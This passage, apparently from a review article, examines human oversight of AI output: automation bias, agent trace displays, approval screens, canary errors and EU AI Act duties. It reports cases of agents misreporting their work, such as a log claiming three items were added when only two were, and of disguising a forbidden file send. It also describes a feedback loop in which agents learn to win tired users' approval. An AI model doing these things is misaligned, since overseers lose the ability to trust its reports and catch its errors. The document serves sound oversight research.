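Unlike the forcing steps and delays, a warning can give reviewers new evidence that an output is wrong, if it appears mainly on wrong outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

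Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three AI models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but under 100%, and green at 100%.

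Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

This randomised trial's result is promising, but the average score combines cases with right and wrong advice. The physicians may have caught more errors, made better use of right advice, or both. They may also just have become more suspicious, which is a good strategy when half of the recommendations are wrong. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. With an AI that is wrong in one case out of ten, the same effect would raise the average score by only 1.5 points, and a loss of less than 2 points on each of the other nine cases would cancel it.

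The trial also tested the two parts of the warning together. The general statement about accuracy can only change how much people trust the AI overall, while the traffic light can help them judge which recommendations to trust. How well it does this depends on how often it is red for wrong advice and green for right advice. One of the three models behind the light was GPT-5.1, which might share some of ChatGPT's mistakes.

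### Reviewing the record of an agent's work

When an AI agent finishes a task, a reviewer may have to check dozens of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how to display these steps. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that browses the web and records a trace, a log of its steps with summaries and screenshots.

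The first study tested the existing display. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. When they used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, one participant believed a log entry that said the agent had added three items to a food order, although the basket contained only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed that error, because the log was wrong.

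The second study compared three shorter displays. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary that set out the task's requirements. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible plan can still lead to a wrong answer if the agent carries out one step badly.

The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with it (Hedges' g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, the rise in confidence is worrying because reviewers who feel sure of a wrong answer have little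 reason to check it again.

### Approval screens that state the consequences

Approval requests raise a related problem, because an action can look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent had filled the file with the raw invoices several steps earlier.

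The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The next added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of earlier steps. The last contained the same facts as the log and also stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoices and would go to the auditor. It left people to judge whether the action was allowed.

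The table includes d′ and c, calculated from the reported totals. As before, the signal is a wrong output, so refusing an unsafe action counts as a hit.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions refused | d′ | c | Median time | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
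| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Each richer screen made people better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones and more inclined to refuse. The evidence is stronger for the second effect. Between the simplest screen and the consequence screen, c (the measure of inclination to refuse, where lower means more inclined) fell by about four standard errors, while d′ (the measure of ability to tell the actions apart) rose by a little under two. These rough figures treat every decision as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

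It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helps reviewers more than just providing the log. After adjustment, people's approval rate for unsafe actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. They decided about five seconds faster than with the log, and their workload was about the same. The statement did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each screen.

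Half of the actions in this test were unsafe, which is far more than most users will see. If only 10 of 1,000 actions were unsafe and people responded as they did in the study, the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions than the short description. It would also lead people to refuse 58 more harmless actions and add 4.7 hours to their review time. That is about 19 needless refusals and an hour and a half of extra work for each additional unsafe action stopped, which could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for routine file edits. People who rarely see an unsafe action would probably also read less carefully than these volunteers did, as the research on approval fatigue suggests.

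The consequence screen also depends on the software working out the consequence correctly. The statements in the user study were accurate, but in a separate test the software detected only 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on the statement could easily approve the violations it missed. When Hossain and colleagues let the software block actions automatically, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. For violations that software can detect this well, blocking the action may be better than describing it to a person.

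### Better discrimination or just more rejection

No design in these studies has been shown to catch more errors without a cost in time or rejected good advice.

| Change | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | Load or time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forcing steps for meal choices | More | Probably slightly more | No harder, but more complex |
| Answering first with heart sounds | No more, possibly fewer | Unclear | Two judgements per case |
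| Assumptions question about a plan | Unclear | No clear change | No clear change |
| Delayed or selective advice on faces | More with some designs | More | Unclear |
| Counterfactual explanations | Not shown | Fewer | Lower load when the AI is right |
| Accuracy notice and traffic light | Probably more | Unclear | Unclear |
| Requirements and assumptions in an agent's trace | No clear change | No clear change | Faster |
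| Consequence screen instead of a short description | More | Probably slightly more | Twice the time and a higher workload |

The changes most likely to help reviewers tell right output from wrong give them evidence about the specific output they are checking. Approval screens that show the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps do this, and so does a traffic light if its colours are accurate. Support for both is still weak, because the rise in d′ with the richer screens could be partly chance and the traffic-light trial did not separate right advice from wrong.

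Delaying AI advice or showing it selectively mostly seems to make people accept less of it, so these changes suit a poor AI or work in which accepting an error is very harmful.

Cognitive forcing falls in between. It adds no evidence, so it can improve discrimination only if reviewers can judge the case themselves and are willing to act on their own judgement. People without AI found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, so reviewers had some ability that forcing could prompt them to use. The people who listened to heart sounds had that ability too, but they trusted the AI's advertised accuracy more than their own judgement.

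## How should review work be organised?

Even a good interface only helps reviewers who know the subject, have time to check the output and are free to reject it. These conditions depend on the employer, who chooses, trains and pays the reviewers and decides how many cases each one gets.

### Experience and training

Experienced reviewers resist wrong advice better than novices, but they still accept a lot of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

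| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. If an AI were right 95% of the time, the most and least experienced groups would differ by about 4 percentage points in overall accuracy, but by 26 points on the cases the AI got wrong. An employer who looked only at overall results might conclude that junior staff review nearly as well as senior staff.

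AI training does not remove the problem. In a trial before the one on warnings, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did so. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

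*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no added errors. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, the gap on each of those cases was about 23 points. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course helped. The comparison group also had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap may be help that the other group missed.

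Warning people that an AI system can make errors may get them to check its output more. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some participants read that the system could make errors, others read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest got only general information. The warning about errors increased checking, but the reminder of responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, although this correlation does not show that the warning improved their choices.

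Kupfer and colleagues cite flight-simulator research in which making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. A sentence about responsibility in the instructions may be too weak, and people may have to expect that someone will ask about their results. Warnings are not reliable either, since the students in the prescribing experiment accepted many false alerts after being clearly told to double-check them.

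Training can also let people see the system fail. Kupfer and colleagues describe earlier process-control experiments in which people who encountered errors during training relied on the system less afterwards. This is an improvement only if they mainly rely less on wrong outputs, so trainees should also practise on correct outputs that look odd.

### Paying people to think

Reviewers may accept wrong output because checking it isn't worth their while. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set out when a person who wants to maximise their own gain should accept an AI's answer without working on the problem:

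AI's chance of being right ≥ person's own chance − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of working out an answer feels like a cost of 1.2 pence, the last term is 0.2. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone then does just as well by accepting the answers of an AI that is right 60% of the time. A bonus for right answers that people work out themselves can remove this bias, and here it would have to be 1.5 pence.

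The researchers tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept that answer or classify the image themselves. The maximum total pay was the same in all three groups.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI was less sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
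| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if self-solved | 3p, plus 6p if self-solved and eligible |
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but some people gamed them. One participant admitted to choosing "solve" for the money even when the AI's recommendation was correct. The third row probably overstates the gaming, though, because people who solve a problem honestly often reach the same answer as the AI.

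The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, but with 60 people per group, chance alone could normally easily produce an effect that small (d = 0.09). Their test seems to have counted statistical weights as extra participants. The same problem affects their most encouraging result, a rise from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people usually judge better than the AI does.

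The targeted bonus also increased cognitive load and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus could still be worthwhile where a wrong answer is worse than an unfinished case. However, it depends on the AI's confidence, so it gives people no extra reason to check wrong answers that the AI gives with high confidence.

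### How many outputs should people review?

If software sends people fewer outputs to review, they can give each one more attention, but they can catch errors only in the outputs that the software selects.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 20 are wrong. A team that rushes through all 1,000 catches 30% of the errors, or 6. If the team reviews only the 200 riskiest outputs, it can spend five times as long on each. Those 200 contain 16 of the 20 errors, and the team catches 60% of those, or 9.6 on average. Selective review therefore catches more errors, although 4 of the 20 go out unreviewed.

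These numbers are invented, and the result reverses easily. Selective review catches more errors only if

share of all errors that are selected × share of those that reviewers catch > share that full review catches

| Selective review of 200 outputs | Errors selected | Errors caught | Errors caught by full review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 16 | 9.6 | 6 |
| The rule selects only half of the errors | 10 | 6.0 | 6 |
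| The rule selects only 40% of the errors | 8 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Extra time does not help, so reviewers still catch 30% | 16 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Software picks the 200 at random | 4 | 2.4 | 6 |

The outcome in the fourth row is a real possibility. In the experiment with hotel reviews, people who stood to lose money spent longer on each decision but were hardly more accurate. However, selective review reduces needless rejections. If the team rejects 5% of the correct outputs it sees, it will reject 49 under full review and about 9 under selective review.

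*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to select cases for human review. The AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system uses it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, limiting people's choice like this makes the final decisions more accurate. But the probability holds only on average, so some of the single answers that nobody reviews will be wrong.

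A selection rule can also stop working when the AI or its cases change. Reviewers may not notice, because they never see the 800 outputs the rule doesn't select. A random audit of those outputs helps, but a small one is weak evidence. If 4 of the 800 are wrong, a sample of 50 has only a 23% chance of including an error. If the rule gets worse and misses 12 errors, the chance rises only to 54%. The employer would have to combine many audits to detect the change.

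Most selection rules are based only on how risky an output is. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, argue that these rules should also depend on how busy the reviewer is. Their proposed system for submarine crews would estimate workload from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of other vessels nearby. The system would hold back low-value cybersecurity alerts when the crew is busy, but let more through when outside connections make an attack more likely.

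Conklin and colleagues would also log every alert the software handled alone and regularly send some to the crew for review. Nobody has tested the design. Its central assumption is that such data can predict how well people review, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis.

The order of a queue matters for similar reasons. Their system would use the crew's capacity on the most valuable checks first. An office could likewise review its riskiest cases first, so that any left at the end of a shift are the least risky. But reviewers may then learn to expect no errors late in the queue.

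### Planting errors to measure detection

To find out whether reviewers catch errors, an employer needs cases with known answers. Agreement rates are not enough because a careful reviewer and a careless one can score the same, as with Claude Code's approval rate. A count of caught errors is not enough either, because nobody knows how many the reviewers missed.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses them might then get a break, a different task or more training. They don't say how many planted errors this takes, but a standard formula gives a rough answer:

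number of planted errors ≈ 3.84 × r × (1 − r) ÷ m²

Here r is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and m is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. If a reviewer catches about half the errors, it takes about 24 planted errors to estimate r to within 20 percentage points, 96 to within 10, and 384 to within 5. Ten planted errors are too few to judge one person, because a reviewer who catches five of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

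Measuring one reviewer's accuracy with planted errors takes time. If a reviewer handles 200 outputs a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, the reviewer will need 48 working days to see 96 planted errors. A team of 12 would see that many in four days, but the result would describe the team's average, not any one member's accuracy. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands also couldn't reliably measure individual accuracy, because each tester had only one planted command.

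Planted errors can also produce a misleading detection rate. If they are easier to spot than real errors, the rate will be too high. Planting also makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more watchful. That could be a benefit in itself, but the measured rate would then apply only while the planting continues. The employer should also mix in correct outputs that look suspicious, as Peh and colleagues advise. The system must remove planted errors before they take effect, so that a test prescription, for example, never reaches a patient.

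Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance. They also warn that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it (Goodhart's law). A reviewer whose job depends on finding planted errors may learn to recognise those and pay less attention to other errors.

### Breaks, rotation and second readers

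Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, moving people between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes reviews among several people. These precautions are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues present no experiment that measures how many more AI errors reviewers catch as a result. The evidence on approval fatigue doesn't show whether the precautions work either, because tiredness may not be the main cause of approval fatigue.

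How much a second reader helps depends on whether the two readers miss different errors and how carefully each one checks. If each catches 30% of errors independently of the other, together they catch 51%. If both miss the same errors, the second reader adds nothing. Each may also check less carefully because they rely on the other, and if that cuts their individual detection rates from 30% to below about 16%, two independent readers do worse than one careful reader. If either reader can reject an output, needless rejections also rise, from 5% to nearly 10% if the readers are independent.

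In a flight-simulator experiment that Kupfer and colleagues cite, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. But crew members who decide together are not independent, so the result may not apply to two reviewers who judge a case separately. An employer who uses a second reviewer should probably hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has decided.

### Does review work weaken reviewers' skills?

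Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that AI agents, as currently designed, make people worse at overseeing them. As an agent takes over more work, its user practises less and loses touch with the details. The user then has to judge long, fast-moving records of the agent's work and step in on the rare occasions when something goes wrong. This is a version of what Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation, in which a more capable system leaves people less prepared to take over.

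They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent using users' approvals as a sign of good work, a tired user who approves a confident, easily skimmed summary rewards the agent for producing more like it. Later users would then find errors harder to see.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from self-reports, research on other kinds of automation, and studies of tasks such as essay writing, not from measurements of how many errors the same reviewers catch over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while its plan is still running. The mammogram results suggest that a loss of skill would matter, since the most experienced radiologists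 caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced.

One remedy is to have reviewers regularly do some of the work without AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly proposes giving people some tasks that an efficient system would have given to an AI, so that they can still judge the results. This sacrifices some efficiency, but it also lets the employer measure how accurate people are alone, which is one of the baselines needed to tell whether working with the AI helps.

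### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person must meet four conditions to oversee an AI system effectively. The examples in the last column apply these conditions to review work.

| Condition | Meaning | How badly organised work can prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does or its effects | The system acts before anyone can override it |
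| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to see a risk and what to do about it | The reviewer has only seconds per case |
| Self-control | The person can stay attentive and act on their own decisions | Shifts are exhausting or very dull |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | Pay rewards fast approval |

A reviewer's intentions can conflict even when they are all well-meant. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to choose the best job candidates and also guard against unfair AI scores. Correcting an unfair score may mean inviting someone who looks less suitable. Accountability may make reviewers more attentive, but if they have to write a report every time they override the AI, they may let doubtful outputs pass.

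*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and research on job design to recommend that the work be stimulating, allow some autonomy and give people a role they identify with. These are reasonable aims for any job, but the workshops did not test whether meeting these aims leads reviewers to miss fewer errors.

Individual reviewers cannot do everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects single outputs; for example, a radiologist changes an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, developers or others look for patterns across many cases and may retrain the AI or change how people use it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts.

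The heart-sound trial shows why the systemic layer matters. Few participants noticed on their own that the AI was getting worse, but someone who compared its answers with confirmed diagnoses across many patients would have had a much better chance.

Gaube and colleagues also break the reviewer's task into parts that an employer can check. The necessary information must be available, and reviewers must notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible in the time they have. The researchers turned these points into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. The researchers have not shown that organisations that use the template catch more errors.

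### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those used to select job applicants. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

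The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

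None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The reasons given on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, include delays to technical standards and to the appointment of national authorities. If a type of system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, its provider can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly.

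The same amendment rewrote the separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and creates an awareness duty that is hard to enforce. The experiments support the concern about awareness. Kupfer and colleagues' warning increased checking, but physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse with flawed advice. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate or caseload limit, and it does not mention the opposite error, rejecting correct output.

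### Responsibility without control

A serious objection to oversight duties is that they can shift blame to people who could not have prevented the harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible but lack the means to act. A company could then blame the reviewer who clicked "approve", even though the company chose the AI, the interface and the caseload.

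Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who lacks any one of these is not an effective overseer and is not morally to blame for an error. Several people can share responsibility, including managers who meet the same conditions. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ, so a court could still reach another conclusion.

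People's sense of responsibility also seems to depend on whether they had a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment about a drone crash, overseers without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. These findings concern how people felt, not who was at fault, but they suggest that giving someone a formal duty without real options may not even make them feel responsible.

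An employer can calculate whether a caseload leaves enough time for proper checks. A reviewer who gets 1,000 outputs in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes a minute, the reviewer can check at most 480 and has to pass or reject the other 520 largely unseen. If one of those 520 is wrong, the person who set the caseload had more power to prevent the error than the reviewer did.
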